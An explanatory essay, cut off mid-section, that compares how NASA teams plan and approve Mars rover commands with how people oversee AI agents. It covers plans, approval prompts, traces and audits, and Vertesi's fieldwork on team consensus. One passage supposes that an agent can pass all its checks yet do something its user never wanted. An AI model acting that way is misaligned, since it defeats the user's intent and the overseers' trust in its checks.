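# How human teams share control of a remote machine: Mars rover operations and the oversight of AI agents

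## How Mars rovers and AI agents are directed

A Mars rover is a wheeled robot that drives across Mars, photographs the surface and analyses its rocks and soil. NASA has landed five since 1997, and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs them. A team on Earth chooses what the rover will do, sends it about a day's worth of commands, and learns the results afterwards.

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by planning and acting through software tools, for instance by editing a program or filling in a web form. Like a rover team, the person who starts an agent says what they want, leaves most of the steps to the machine, and learns what it did at intervals, or only at the end.

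The five rovers belong to four missions. The distances come from NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026).

- Mars Pathfinder carried Sojourner, a rover the size of a microwave oven, which covered about 100 metres in 1997 over 83 sols. A sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes.
- Spirit and Opportunity, the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, landed in 2004 for missions of 90 sols. Spirit lasted until 2010 and drove 7.7 kilometres; Opportunity lasted until 2018 and drove 45.16.
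- Curiosity landed in Gale Crater in 2012 and is still at work, with 38 kilometres behind it.
- Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, collects rock samples, and passed Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026.

### Why nobody steers a rover live

A radio signal takes between 3 and 22.4 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on their orbital positions, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. Scott Maxwell, who drove both Spirit and Opportunity, explained in Universe Today's *How to Drive a Mars Rover, Part 2* that if a driver pushed a joystick forward, the rover would get the signal perhaps ten minutes later, and the driver would wait another ten to see whether it had moved. *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations* (Leger, Trebi-Ollennu and colleagues) gives Spirit's speed as about 130 metres an hour when it drove without stopping to look for obstacles. At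 that speed, with a ten-minute delay each way, a driver who saw a boulder in the latest picture and braked at once would stop the rover about 43 metres past where it took the picture.

A driver could cope with the delay by moving the rover a little and waiting, but contact is also scarce. Mars's rotation hides Earth from a rover for about 12 hours a day, and sending much data directly to Earth would take a bigger radio and more power than a rover can carry. Rovers therefore relay most of their data through spacecraft orbiting Mars. The orbiters passed over Spirit and Opportunity four times a sol, for about fifteen minutes each time, and Spirit normally used one or two of these passes (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009, *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations*). Engineers sent commands once a sol, in the Martian morning. They call the commands the uplink and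 the returning data the downlink.

### One sol of Spirit's early mission

NASA's *Spirit Does a “Jig” at Laguna Hollow* describes how Spirit dug a trench on its 47th sol, in February 2004. The rover was in Laguna Hollow, a circular depression whose fine, dust-like soil had drawn the scientists there. It moved one front wheel back and forth 11 times, cutting 7 centimetres into the ground. The team wanted to place the instruments on the rover's arm inside the trench on sol 48, but could not finish the arm commands until pictures showed exactly where the trench walls were.

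Each sol's commands depend on the results of the sol before, and the team has one Martian night to write them. In the first months, this cycle took about 18 hours, spread over three shifts, according to Parke and Mishkin's *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (2005). Among other insiders, Leger and colleagues describe a 16-hour planning cycle, while Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, say that the schedule left 19.5 hours for work on the ground.

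The cycle began with the downlink in the Martian afternoon, before the solar-powered rover shut down for the night. Engineers checked the rover's condition and the results of the day's commands. Instrument specialists did the same for the cameras and spectrometers. The scientists, in groups of about ten organised by theme, such as geology or the atmosphere, studied the new pictures and drew up requests. *Spirit Sol 14* (2009), a rover driver's diary entry, describes an assessment meeting where a huge stereo print from the hazard cameras hung on the wall beside a picture of the ground so sharp that each pixel covered half a millimetre.

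Spirit and Opportunity's scientists and engineers then chose the rover's next activities at a daily meeting called the Science Operations Working Group. On the typical day that Parke and Mishkin chart, the meeting lasted two hours and about 66 people attended. The scientists deliberately requested more than the rover could do, because at this stage they had only a rough idea of the resources available and wanted to make sure that none went unused. A 2004 report in *Today* describes one of Opportunity's meetings, where the draft schedule far exceeded the rover's resources and the science team's leader, Steve Squyres, was happy with it. The group then had to fit the requests to the hours, electricity and data volume that the sol allowed.

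An engineer called the tactical activity planner combined the surviving requests with the rover's own needs in a detailed timetable. The timetable had to follow the flight rules for operating the rover and its instruments safely. The planning software, MAPGEN, could build the whole timetable automatically, fitting in close to the greatest possible number of observations. Bresina and colleagues report that planners rarely used this feature, because they had to present and defend the timetable to scientists and engineers at an approval meeting, and the automatic plans had no structure that a person could easily explain. Planners instead added requests a few at a time and kept track of the plan as it grew.

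Instrument specialists then wrote the commands for the cameras and spectrometers, and rover planners, the engineers whom outsiders usually call rover drivers, wrote those for the wheels and the arm. The planners worked in a three-dimensional simulation built from the rover's own pictures, where, as Maxwell said, they could tip the rover over or drive it off a cliff and lose nothing. The commands for a drive include limits as well as distances and turns. The rover must halt if it tilts too far, if it enters a zone around a rock, or at a given time so that the afternoon's pictures are ready for the orbiter. Changes came late, and *Spirit Sol 14* describes so many last-minute alterations to a colleague's careful commands that its writer expected a mistake somewhere and was astonished when the sol went well.

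Checking took up much of the rest of the night. Barrett and colleagues describe the routine after five years, when it was quicker but still had the same sequence of checks. The team met to approve the timetable together with the simulated movements, and met again to approve the finished commands. Software then merged everything, and a simulation checked the result for timing errors and broken flight rules. The commands could go to Mars only after a final inspection.

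To send commands directly to a rover, an antenna on Earth must point at Mars while the rover's antenna points at Earth, and the team must send the commands early enough to arrive in that interval. The engineer Pegah Pashai explains in NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* that the Perseverance team lists the exact sending times on a "radiation sheet" and gives it to a controller. John Callas, a member of the Spirit team, told The Planetary Society in *Spirit Set to Roll Off Lander Thursday* that missing an uplink meant the team had "blown a sol", at a cost of about $4 million a day.

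After the trench commands arrived, Spirit photographed the trench's wall and floor with its microscopic imager on sol 48, then placed a spectrometer on the floor for a reading of about 12 hours, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Exploration Rover Updates 21 Feb 2004* (2004). The next cycle began with these results.

### Two speeds of planning, and who does what

All of this is tactical planning, which means turning the latest data into the rover's next commands before a deadline. Strategic planning looks weeks or months ahead and sets the aims that tactical planning serves, such as reaching a certain crater. NASA Tech Briefs' *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers* (2007) explains that JPL separated the two so that the tactical planners could concentrate on the night's deadline, while the strategic planners kept ordinary hours and dealt with organisations that did not run on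 Mars time. The strategic planners also gave each shift a starting point, which Barrett and colleagues call the "sol path". It recommended a type of activity for the day and limited how much data that activity should produce. If a drive failed or a rock turned out to be interesting, the planners pushed the later goals back.

Job titles shift from mission to mission, but the same jobs recur. NASA JPL's *Science Operations* sets most of them out for Curiosity:

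- Scientists interpret the data and argue for observations. A chair leads their daily meeting towards consensus and decides if they cannot reach it, and a long-term planner keeps the strategic aims in view.
- Instrument specialists each look after one instrument. The payload downlink lead reports on its health and its data; the payload uplink lead writes and checks its commands.
- Rover planners write and check the driving and arm commands, and comment on whether the scientists' targets are within reach.
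- The tactical uplink lead guides the engineering side of the shift that produces the commands.
- The mission manager reports on the rover's condition at the science meeting. On Perseverance the operations teams answer to mission managers, as Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*, describe.

In NASA's *New Software, New Drill Target, and an Existential Question*, Perseverance engineer Matt Muszynski asks who is controlling the rover and answers, "All of us are, and none of us are." He points out that the controller who transmits the commands did not write them. The instrument specialist wrote them, but in text that the rover cannot read. The engineer who converted the text does not know how long the camera's exposure should be. No one on the team could therefore check all of a sol's commands alone, which is one reason the team holds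 so many meetings.

### What an AI agent is

In December 2025 JPL gave part of a rover planner's job to an AI model. According to NASA, Anthropic's Claude models chose the waypoints for two Perseverance drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Waypoints are the places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Engineers tested the resulting commands on a virtual replica of the rover before sending them. The model proposed a route, and people and older software did the rest, whereas an AI agent also carries out the steps.

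Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a text or respond to it. The model by itself only produces output. The software around it makes it an agent by giving it tools and feeding the results back. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a program crashes and to fix it. The model first writes a short plan to reproduce the crash, find the faulty part, change it and run the tests. It then produces a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running the program. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result, here an error message, to the text the model receives next. The model uses that result to produce another call. This loop repeats, often many times and with only seconds between steps, until the model produces a closing message, a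 limit on time or money is reached, or somebody stops it. The record of all these steps, calls and messages is the agent's trace.

People can enter this loop at several places. Before the agent starts, they give it instructions, which include the goal, any standing rules, and which files, accounts and tools it may use. Many agents can pause after writing a plan so that a person can read and correct it. During the work, an agent may show an approval prompt, which asks for permission before a particular action, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The user can usually decide which kinds of action need a prompt, and can often switch the prompts off. A person can also watch the trace as it grows and interrupt the agent. In an audit afterwards, someone reads the finished work, the trace, or both. Oversight includes all of these activities, and means knowing, watching, directing and, where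 needed, stopping or correcting an agent.

Each of these has a rough counterpart in Spirit's night. The most important difference here is that the rover team could not skip theirs, while an agent's user may review every step or none. The positions of the planets and the orbiters determined when the team could send commands, and the rover stood still until people had approved its next actions and sent them.

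### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of arrangement supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea from the 1960s onward, partly from the problem of operating a remote mechanical arm over a delayed signal. In a control loop, a person or computer measures the state of something, compares it with the desired state, acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. A person steering a car does this with eyes and hands. Under supervisory control, a computer runs the loop while a person sets its goals and limits. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome.

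An incident that Leger and colleagues describe from Spirit's 155th sol fits the definition closely. The rover tilted past 22 degrees as it climbed over a hummock, and its software halted the drive. No human could have taken part in the stop, but people had chosen the tilt limit, and after studying the data they raised it for the next sol's drive. The fast control loop ran on the rover, while the slow one ran through the team in Pasadena about once a day.

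An AI agent has the same two loops. In one, it runs a test, gets an error, changes the code and runs the test again without its user. In the other, the user looks in now and then and adjusts the instructions. The agent's checks capture what people want less closely than the rover's do, though. Software can compare a rover's tilt with the 22-degree limit, but it has no similar measure for a request to "tidy up the customer database". An agent can pass every check it has and still have done something its user never wanted.

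### The question and the kinds of evidence

For nearly three decades, rover teams have supervised machines they can never inspect in person. Which of their practices could help people organise the oversight of AI agents, and which depend on conditions unique to Mars?

Much of what outsiders know about rover teams comes from ethnography, in which researchers observe a group's work over a long period and often take part in it. Ethnography can show how people come to agree and how they learn to understand the rover, including habits that no procedure mentions. But it cannot show that a mission would have gone worse without those habits, since there was no second team doing things differently. Schedules and staffing records give firmer numbers on how many hours and people planning takes. The engineers' own papers record which decisions they handed to software and how it performed, but the engineers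 are describing systems they built.

Reports of accidents, on Mars and among AI agents, can trace how one error led to the next, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody counts unnoticed near misses. Experiments on people who supervise agents come closest to showing cause and effect, but they usually involve short tasks in which participants have little to lose. Fieldwork in offices and usage data from AI companies better reflect ordinary practice. Usage data can cover very large numbers of people, but a log shows only that someone approved an action, not whether they had read it.

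## Fieldwork on how mission teams agree on a plan and divide authority

Every day, Spirit and Opportunity's Science Operations Working Group had to turn what dozens of scientists wanted into one plan for each rover. Janet Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton University, spent years observing how the group did this. Her findings matter to any group that directs a machine together, because its members must also decide who may give the machine instructions and who may refuse.

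### How Vertesi studied the rover team

Vertesi began the work as a doctoral student at Cornell University, where Steve Squyres, who led the science team, also worked. New Books Network's *Janet Vertesi, Seeing like a Rover* dates her immersive fieldwork to 2006–2008. By then both rovers had outlasted their 90-sol missions by years, and most of the scientists were working from their own universities and meeting by teleconference. The equipment "kind of sometimes worked", Vertesi recalled in The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2025). She therefore saw a settled routine among people who knew each other well, not the night shifts and crowded rooms of 2004.

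She sat in on planning meetings, interviewed team members and worked on the mission herself, calibrating the rovers' pictures. In her 2015 book about the team, *Seeing Like a Rover*, she uses false first names, which helped people to speak openly. But The Space Review's article *Seeing Like A Rover* points out that a reader can easily identify the book's unnamed "principal investigator", the scientist who answers to NASA for the mission's science, as Squyres.

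Because Vertesi is Canadian, US arms-export rules kept her from observing the engineers who controlled the rovers, according to The New Inquiry's *Pushing Pixels*. Her evidence is therefore better on how the scientists agreed about what they wanted than on how the engineers judged what was safe.

Rover team members repeatedly told researchers that their mission was uniquely harmonious and that other NASA missions were hierarchical and fragmented. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to test this claim by comparing the rover mission with others. Vertesi chose the Cassini mission to Saturn as her second case and published the comparison as *Shaping Science* (2020) after a decade of fieldwork. She told Issar, in *Q&A with Janet Vertesi, Author of Shaping Science*, that sociologists often enter an organisation at one level, among the executives or on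 the shop floor, and see it only from there. She moved between levels and institutions to avoid this. At one point she also employed several other ethnographers, who observed from different positions and compared their accounts with hers.

### A planning meeting, step by step

The scientists worked in theme groups. *Working on Mars*, a set of slides about the mission's workrooms, lists five: geochemistry, soil and rock, geology, atmosphere, and long-term planning. Scientists usually used a picture to argue for an observation. Vertesi told Owens, in *How Organizations & Teams Shape Science* (2025), that people put huge images from the rover's point of view into PowerPoint and covered them with arrows, boxes and text in Comic Sans, ignoring the program's templates and bullet points. Everyone could start from the same view of the ground, and the finished picture showed what they had agreed to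 do there.

Next, the team had to fit the requests into the sol. Vertesi told Issar that a mission team's main decision was how to divide time, power and data. Scientists and engineers also had different concerns when they looked at the same picture. Times Higher Education's *Seeing Like a Rover* describes how scientists wanted to understand Mars, engineers did not want to put the rovers at risk, and the team had to adjust the balance between the two every day.

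The meeting closed with a poll in which each person answered the question "Are you happy?", usually with "I'm happy." The rover team worked by consensus, so a plan went ahead once all the members said they could accept it, even if they weren't delighted with it. If someone could not say so, the group drew that person into further discussion. Rover scientists had to answer in front of colleagues, who would want to hear the reason for a no, whereas a user who gets an approval prompt from an AI agent answers a similar question alone and can click yes without further thought.

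*My first day roving on Mars* is a new tactical activity planner's account of shadowing a colleague on an Opportunity shift in August 2013. The shift was supposed to be easy. Scientists dialled in from all over the country to choose between two rocks. After some debate and some advice from the rover planners, they chose the one with the easier approach. The rover would drive towards it and photograph the tracks from its previous drive. The scientists signed off, and the engineers started to build the plan.

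The drive covered only a couple of metres, but it would have taken the battery dangerously low because two long instrument observations on the previous sol had left Opportunity at 80 per cent charge. The engineers added a morning "nap" so that the rover could recharge in the sun. This helped, but the plan needed several more revisions before it cleared the required minimum by 0.1 amp-hour.

Meanwhile, the rover planners had begun to worry about a rock in Opportunity's path. It was small by human standards, but the rover would have to straddle it, and the instrument arm hangs down slightly during a drive. The planners put their three-dimensional simulation on a screen and rotated it so everyone could see the rock from all sides. The newcomer quietly asked whether the rover could raise its arm as it crossed, and learned that the arm bobs around, especially over a big rock. A few minutes later,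 a scientist on the telephone line asked the same question. The tactical uplink lead replied, "Too risky." The team judged that its pictures were not good enough to justify crossing, so Opportunity would drive up to the rock, stop, and photograph it in more detail.

The shift ended about two hours late. In the final walk-through, engineers around the room called out "check!" as they confirmed that the plan represented their own part correctly. When scientists said "happy" at the close of their meeting, they meant that they were willing to go ahead with the plan as a whole.

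### Who could propose, and who could refuse

Any member of the science team could propose an observation or hold up a plan by saying they were not happy with it, but they needed the right kind of reason. Vertesi told Issar that scientists on the Mars team would have found an appeal to fairness "entirely foreign". By this logic, a spectrometer specialist could argue that a reading would help explain a rock, but would gain little by complaining that the spectrometer had not had its turn that week.

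Engineers could object that a plan would endanger the rover or break a limit, such as the minimum battery charge, and they did not need a poll to do so. On the 2013 shift, the tactical uplink lead ruled out raising the arm in two words, and the new drive stopped short of where the scientists had wanted to go. One shift is too little evidence to tell how often engineers restricted plans like this or how often scientists persuaded them to change their minds, and Vertesi could not observe the engineers at work. But scientists and engineers renegotiated the balance of risk every day, so at least some of the safety objections must have been open to argument.

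The team decided by consensus what it wanted from the rover, but a few engineers could stop any part of the plan that looked unsafe.

The principal investigator had more formal authority than anyone else on the science team and used much of it to keep decisions with the group. Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012) describes Squyres and Arvidson, a professor at Washington University, leading the morning meeting's discussion of what the rover should do. In slides for the US National Academies, Vertesi describes a principal investigator who "reinforces a flat hierarchy", with decisions starting from the ordinary members and roles rotating among them.

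Team members liked to tell a story from early in the mission, when someone suggested that they vote on what to do and the principal investigator answered, "No, we don't vote here!" According to Vertesi, he did not want to create factions or deepen existing divisions. The people who lost a vote would still have had to help carry out the plan and return the next day to make another. Although the team was flat, it had a leader who imposed the rule that everyone had to agree, and its members accepted his authority to choose how they made decisions.

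### How a flat team kept order

A team that needs everyone to agree could easily argue all night. Vertesi calls the rover team a "charismatic collective" and compares it with religious and activist groups, whose members settle conflicts by restating their commitment to the common cause. For the rover team, that cause was the rover and its science. One member told her that what the team decided together was best for them.

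The way team members spoke helped them agree. They talked constantly about being happy and taking part, and one explained that the aim was for everyone to leave the meeting with "a sense of ownership of the plan". Another was more pragmatic, saying, "This whole thing is negotiation, it helps to sound enthusiastic." A scientist who sounded enthusiastic about a colleague's observation could hope for similar support later.

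Fear of losing a rover also helped the team agree. The rovers were working far beyond their planned lifetimes and could fail on any sol, a threat the team called "the sniper". Vertesi thought that this threat focused people and brought them into line, because nobody wanted to waste what might be the rover's last day on a quarrel.

The division of work also gave people a reason to understand each other. Vertesi, Pappalardo and a group of mission staff and researchers, including the rover driver Scott Maxwell, described this in *Sociological Considerations for the Success of Planetary Exploration Missions*, a white paper for the committee advising NASA on its planetary missions for 2013–2022. Scientists could take "engineering lite" jobs, such as monitoring the cameras or writing code for them. Junior scientists in these jobs stayed on the line with the engineers all day. They learned what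 the rover could do, and could tell the engineers what an observation was for. The white paper also reports that members were unusually loyal to each other across instruments, jobs and institutions, and deeply attached to the rovers. They even acted out the rovers' movements with their bodies, which Vertesi's article *Seeing like a Rover* links to keeping order in the team.

This evidence doesn't show which habit had the largest effect, because the team had a respected leader, a common danger and years of shared experience at the same time.

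### The bus problem

Vertesi calls the difficulty that all spacecraft teams face the "bus problem". It is like being on a bus with 300 other people, one steering wheel and one camera. Before the passengers can choose where to go and what to photograph, they have to agree on how to make those choices.

The Cassini team had its own solution. Cassini, a multibillion-dollar mission that NASA ran with the European Space Agency, launched in 1997 and studied Saturn, its rings and its moons until 2017. In *Shaping Science* and in her slides, Vertesi uses the pseudonyms "Helen" for the Saturn mission and "Paris" for the Mars mission, but *What NASA missions can teach us about teamwork* (2020), a review of the book, identifies both.

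Cassini had a matrix organisation, in which each scientist belonged to both an instrument team, such as the radar team, and a group for a scientific theme, such as the rings or the moon Titan. The instrument teams were largely autonomous. The mission's early leaders left it to these overlapping groups, rather than an executive team, to plan and rank observations. A radar specialist interested in Titan might therefore argue for the radar in one meeting and for Titan in the next.

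These scientists rarely spoke of consensus. They called their work "integration", by which they meant fitting many groups' separate demands into a plan the spacecraft could carry out. The groups often bartered. One might photograph the rings at a certain hour in exchange for letting another switch on a plasma instrument later. A team member compared the process to Congress because people looked for different allies for each observation. Conflict was normal. As another member put it, "We can't make everyone happy but we can make everyone equally unhappy." The scientists judged a settlement by whether it was fair.

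Vertesi found that each of Cassini's subgroups had its own way of working out what was fair. She compared studying them to studying the United States, where a visitor cannot generalise from Texas to Rhode Island. When several subgroups had to share the spacecraft, they all wanted a fair result but had different ideas of what that meant.

The contrast between the teams showed in how they used office software. At her first Saturn meeting, Vertesi spent most of the time watching scientists and engineers colour in the boxes of a spreadsheet. The rows and columns suited people who each belonged to two groups, and the colours, from green through yellow and orange to pink, showed how far the negotiations had got. The numbers hardly mattered. The Mars team's annotated landscapes instead gave everyone one scene to discuss. Neither team used its program as the makers intended, and Vertesi argues that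 these habits helped to reproduce each team's way of organising itself. Colouring in boxes, for example, gave the Saturn scientists practice in thinking of the mission as a set of separate claims.

### Different agreements, different science

*Shaping Science* mainly argues that the way a team makes decisions affects what it discovers. The Mars rover scientists chose targets that several instruments could study together. One member compared the rover to a Swiss army knife and called it foolish to use only one of its tools. Others spoke of "two-for-one science". This approach gave the team a rounded understanding of particular rocks, dunes and landforms, but little broad coverage and few long series of observations from a single instrument.

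Cassini's scientists mostly used single instruments over long periods. In separate investigations, they learned a great deal about how the dark and bright streaks called spokes change in Saturn's rings and how the temperature of the rings varies with the seasons. But as far as Vertesi knows, hardly anyone asked whether the temperature affected the spokes. When the scientists did have questions that needed several instruments, such as those about the lakes on Titan or the hot spots on the moon Enceladus, they struggled to arrange the observations.

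The difference narrowed with time. The Mars team eventually had enough observations to look across the planet with a single instrument, and researchers could combine Cassini's data once they were public. Still, Saturn scientists admired colleagues who specialized deeply in one instrument, while Mars scientists admired those who brought several together. In her slides, Vertesi also maps who published with whom and finds that co-authorship follows each team's structure. This is useful support because it does not depend on what an observer noticed in a meeting.

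Data sharing followed the same pattern. The usual explanation for the Mars team's open data is that taxpayers paid for them. Vertesi argues that the team also needed openness to do its work, because its members could not interpret a rock together if each group kept its measurements to itself. On Cassini, an instrument team had to compete for its observations, and the white paper defends a team's right to keep such hard-won data private for a time. Under this arrangement, Cassini's camera leader tried to keep control of her group's images and ended up in a cycle of distrust with other scientists.

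Vertesi attributes the teams' different beginnings to "imprinting", the sociologists' term for the lasting effect of the conditions in which an organisation is founded. Cassini inherited a large international team from the days of Voyager, the pair of probes that flew past Saturn in 1980 and 1981. Coordinating everyone was so complicated that one leader brought in an economist with expertise in game theory to help set up systems of exchange. The habit of trading lasted for decades. The rover mission dates from NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" period, when money was short and Silicon Valley was making flat hierarchies and charismatic founders fashionable.

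A scientist who had worked on four missions, including both of these, told Vertesi that a mission is like a living organism, with a personality that it forms at the beginning and never loses, even as the people change. Vertesi found that the teams held on to their habits even more firmly when budgets fell or leaders left. But "never" is too strong, because her co-authorship maps show that changes of leadership and deliberate interventions brought new links between groups that had not published together.

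### Does the organisation matter more than the spacecraft?

The people Vertesi studied told her that they worked as they did because one machine was a rover and the other an orbiter. She disagrees, and told Owens that "it's the organizational form that matters, not the format of the spaceship."

Her best evidence is that some people worked on both missions, so she could watch the same person behave one way in a morning meeting and quite differently in the afternoon with the other team. This is good evidence against the idea that the rover team simply attracted agreeable people. But it does not settle the argument about the spacecraft, because people who switched teams also switched machines. They might have been planning the next day's drive in the morning and an observation more than a year away in the afternoon.

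That difference in timing probably matters. Lakdawalla (2010) explains that engineers lay out most of an orbiter's path years in advance, which makes it safer and more efficient to plan the work early. Cassini's planning began over a year before the observations, which left time for rounds of bargaining and several versions of a spreadsheet. Opportunity's team had one night, and might not have finished if it had bargained over every minute of the rover's day.

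The white paper shows that the spacecraft's design mattered too. When NASA selected Cassini's participants in 1989, the spacecraft was meant to have a movable platform and turntables, which would have let instruments point in different directions. In 1992 a funding crisis led NASA to cut these parts, and engineers fixed the instruments to the body of the spacecraft instead. To aim one instrument, the team now had to turn the whole spacecraft, including every other instrument. The teams still expected to work independently, but the new design no longer allowed it. Team members told the researchers that this made planning more expensive and slower. *A Year in the Life of the Cassini-Huygens Mission*, by Steadman and Ray of JPL (2011), also names the mismatch between the spacecraft's design and its operations as a reason why science planning was hard.

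*Dynamic Reconfiguration in Planetary Exploration*, a separate ethnography by Mazmanian, Cohn and Dourish, draws the line between people and machine less sharply. It describes physical, technological and organisational arrangements that keep reshaping each other. Cassini's lost platform fits this view well, since a budget decision removed it from the spacecraft and its absence then changed the team's meetings.

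Vertesi also argues that later missions have broken the pattern. She told Owens that NASA has since flown orbiters with teams organised like the Mars team, and rovers with teams more like Saturn's. She did not name the missions in the interview, but Curiosity is plausibly one of the rovers. A science team document from JPL lists ten main instruments, each with its own principal investigator. *NASA's New Curiosity Rover Science Chief Takes Charge On Mars* describes a project scientist who coordinates the investigators, though it gives their number as nine.

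Curiosity's formal structure, then, resembles Cassini's. Yet its scientists, like Spirit's, seek consensus at a daily meeting, and the chair decides only if they fail to reach it, as Spaceflight101's *MSL Personnel, Institutions and Support* also records. This mixture partly supports Vertesi, because it shows that a rover mission does not need a single principal investigator. It also suggests that the daily deadline pushes a rover team towards consensus whatever its formal structure, although people who had learned the habit on Spirit and Opportunity may instead have brought it with them. The job descriptions do not show which explanation is right or how often the chair has had to decide.

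The newest cases are harder to use as tests because Vertesi helped to shape them. She was an embedded social scientist and a member of the team for Europa Clipper, a spacecraft launched in October 2024 to study Jupiter's moon Europa. No single instrument can establish whether a place could support life, so she brought lessons from the Mars rovers to a community more used to Saturn's methods. For a proposed Interstellar Probe, whose planners would die before it reached its destination, she recommended the Saturn style as better suited to such a long mission. This work gave her unusual access and shows that mission leaders take her findings seriously. But if Europa Clipper's scientists do cooperate closely, her advice will be part of the reason. The spacecraft also will not reach Jupiter until 2030.

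The two main cases differ in size, cost, age, destination and pace, so the evidence supports a more modest claim than hers. The same scientists behave differently in different organisations, and this affects the questions they ask. Whether the organisation matters more than the spacecraft remains open.

### The case for and against consensus

Consensus is useful for a team whose members each understand only part of a machine. A majority can outvote the one person who knows a plan will not work, but polling every member at least gives that person a chance to speak. Seeking consensus also gives people a reason to find a plan that serves several instruments, since a plan that serves only one may leave other team members unhappy. And the scientists who must work with the result have already publicly accepted it.

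Vertesi says that there is "no one best way" to run a science team, and both of the missions she studied were great successes. The white paper recommends a single leader and shared instruments for questions that need many kinds of data, and separate investigators for questions that one discipline or instrument can answer. It adds that teams need to meet in person at least twice a year to maintain the trust on which cooperation depends. The poll worked mostly because team members had already built this trust, which a group of strangers copying the method would lack.

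More fundamentally, many of Cassini's scientists distrusted consensus because it dampened differences of opinion. One told Vertesi that science is not well served when people "agree not to disagree". On this view, open bargaining is more honest, because the conflicts stay visible in the final plan and nobody has to pretend to like it.

The remark about sounding enthusiastic lends some support to this objection. If enthusiasm is useful in a negotiation, the group may learn from "I'm happy" that a person has stopped arguing, but little about what that person believes. A junior scientist who answers last, after many colleagues have said they are happy, would need some courage to say no. Vertesi's fieldwork does not give a figure for how often rover scientists kept quiet about doubts, and it would be hard to get one by watching meetings, because a silent doubter looks just like someone who agrees.

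A reviewer in The New Inquiry who studied the training of drone pilots finds a related weakness in *Seeing Like a Rover*. Vertesi chose to follow how the team produced agreement day after day, and gave less attention to moments of controversy or bitterness. The reviewer also objects to her phrase "radical collectivity", because consensus among the members does not show how people were chosen as members. The book does not identify the researchers NASA's review panel turned down, or those who never applied.

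In her later work on insiders and outsiders, Vertesi criticizes flat teams. Her slides cite research, some of it from the 1950s and 1970s, reporting that women and minorities do better in hierarchies. A hierarchy has written ranks and duties, so a newcomer can see what a promotion requires and who can grant it. In a flat team, influence depends more on personal relationships, and people easily confuse merit with fitting in. Missions with a single principal investigator may be especially prone to this problem. They can cut costs by up to 30 per cent by relying on existing relationships, which tend to leave out the same people each time.

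Most of the studies behind this argument concern other workplaces, such as government offices and elite firms that were hiring, so they give reason to expect the problem on a flat spacecraft team but do not measure it there. Vertesi's own evidence comes from fieldwork among planetary scientists. She describes strong networks of friends, many of whom had met in graduate school, that sorted people by gender and were overwhelmingly white. Some of the women's networks were more powerful than some of the men's, so gender seemed no longer to matter. Individual women could still be shut out, and colleagues would point to all the other women on the team as proof that sexism was not the reason.

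A more formal structure did not solve the problem on Cassini. Vertesi thinks sexism probably contributed to the camera leader's difficulties. One project scientist talked of having her "mud-wrestle" a man to settle a dispute. Some women gained powerful positions on the mission, but mostly near its end.

The white paper suggests that teams can keep consensus without shutting out new people by inviting new scientists to join at regular intervals, planning openly for succession, and giving younger people real jobs in operations. According to Vertesi's slides, however, programmes that bring in new scientists work better on some missions than on others, depending on how the existing team treats the newcomers.

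## Fieldwork on how teams understand a machine they never touch

Rover scientists cannot inspect the site in person, but to agree on a plan they have to know which rocks the arm can reach, what the cameras will show from a given spot, and which slopes or soils could end the mission.

Three researchers who worked among the Spirit and Opportunity teams studied how people acquire this knowledge. Vertesi studied the teams' work with images. William Clancey's 2009 *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)* draws on his observation of the science teams in 2004 and on interviews with six of the scientists. Zara Mirmalek's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Solar discrepancies*, describes the rehearsals before the landings and the first months on Mars. Clancey and Mirmalek belonged to the same group of NASA-backed social scientists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Vertesi's agreement with either of them.

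### Making a picture trustworthy

The drone crews whom The New Inquiry's reviewer studied could land an aircraft and wipe mosquitoes off its camera, but a rover team can only correct the picture. Each rover carried a calibration target, a small sundial with coloured bands at its corners. The team photographed the target every day and compared its colours with values recorded on Earth. If a red band came out too dim, they could estimate how much the Martian air had changed the light and correct the pictures of the landscape for it.

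Trained calibrators also looked for faults in the pictures and removed differences due to dust or the time of day. The team did not regard the raw picture as the truest one. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover* (Chiappe and Vervaeke, 2021) reports that if a picture was unusable, the scientists learned this at the start of their next planning meeting, and retaking it became a priority.

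Scientists then processed the pictures further by raising the contrast, adding false colours and writing on them. Vertesi calls this "drawing as", which she takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of a figure that a viewer can see as a duck or as a rabbit. Rover scientists went further than the viewer by altering the picture until their colleagues could see the ground in the same way. They might draw a slope as a boundary between two kinds of soil or as a road for the rover.

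Colleagues could trust the colours in these pictures, which might look made up, because anyone could reproduce them. When Vertesi asked a researcher known for his vivid green and purple pictures to show her his technique, he replied, "I just push this button." The software applied a fixed formula that exaggerates small differences in colour. When Vertesi wanted to publish one of the pictures, another scientist offered to make an identical one on the spot. But two people can apply the same formula and still disagree about what a purple patch is made of.

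Marks also accumulate on the images. One scientist, looking at a picture crowded with added data, snapped at a colleague, telling them to show "what's interpreted and what's real". A person reading an AI agent's final message likewise needs to be able to tell the results of a test that ran from the model's interpretation of them.

Reviewing Vertesi's book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, Mazzotti concludes that when a picture seems to show something plainly, or to make the next step obvious, people have already worked out together how to look at it.

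### From coloured bands to a drive

Chiappe and Vervaeke retell an episode from Vertesi's book in which Opportunity's team used a marked-up picture to turn a question about rocks into a route. The team wanted to enter Victoria Crater, which is about 800 metres wide, and study its cliffs, where the bedrock might record how material had built up over millions of years.

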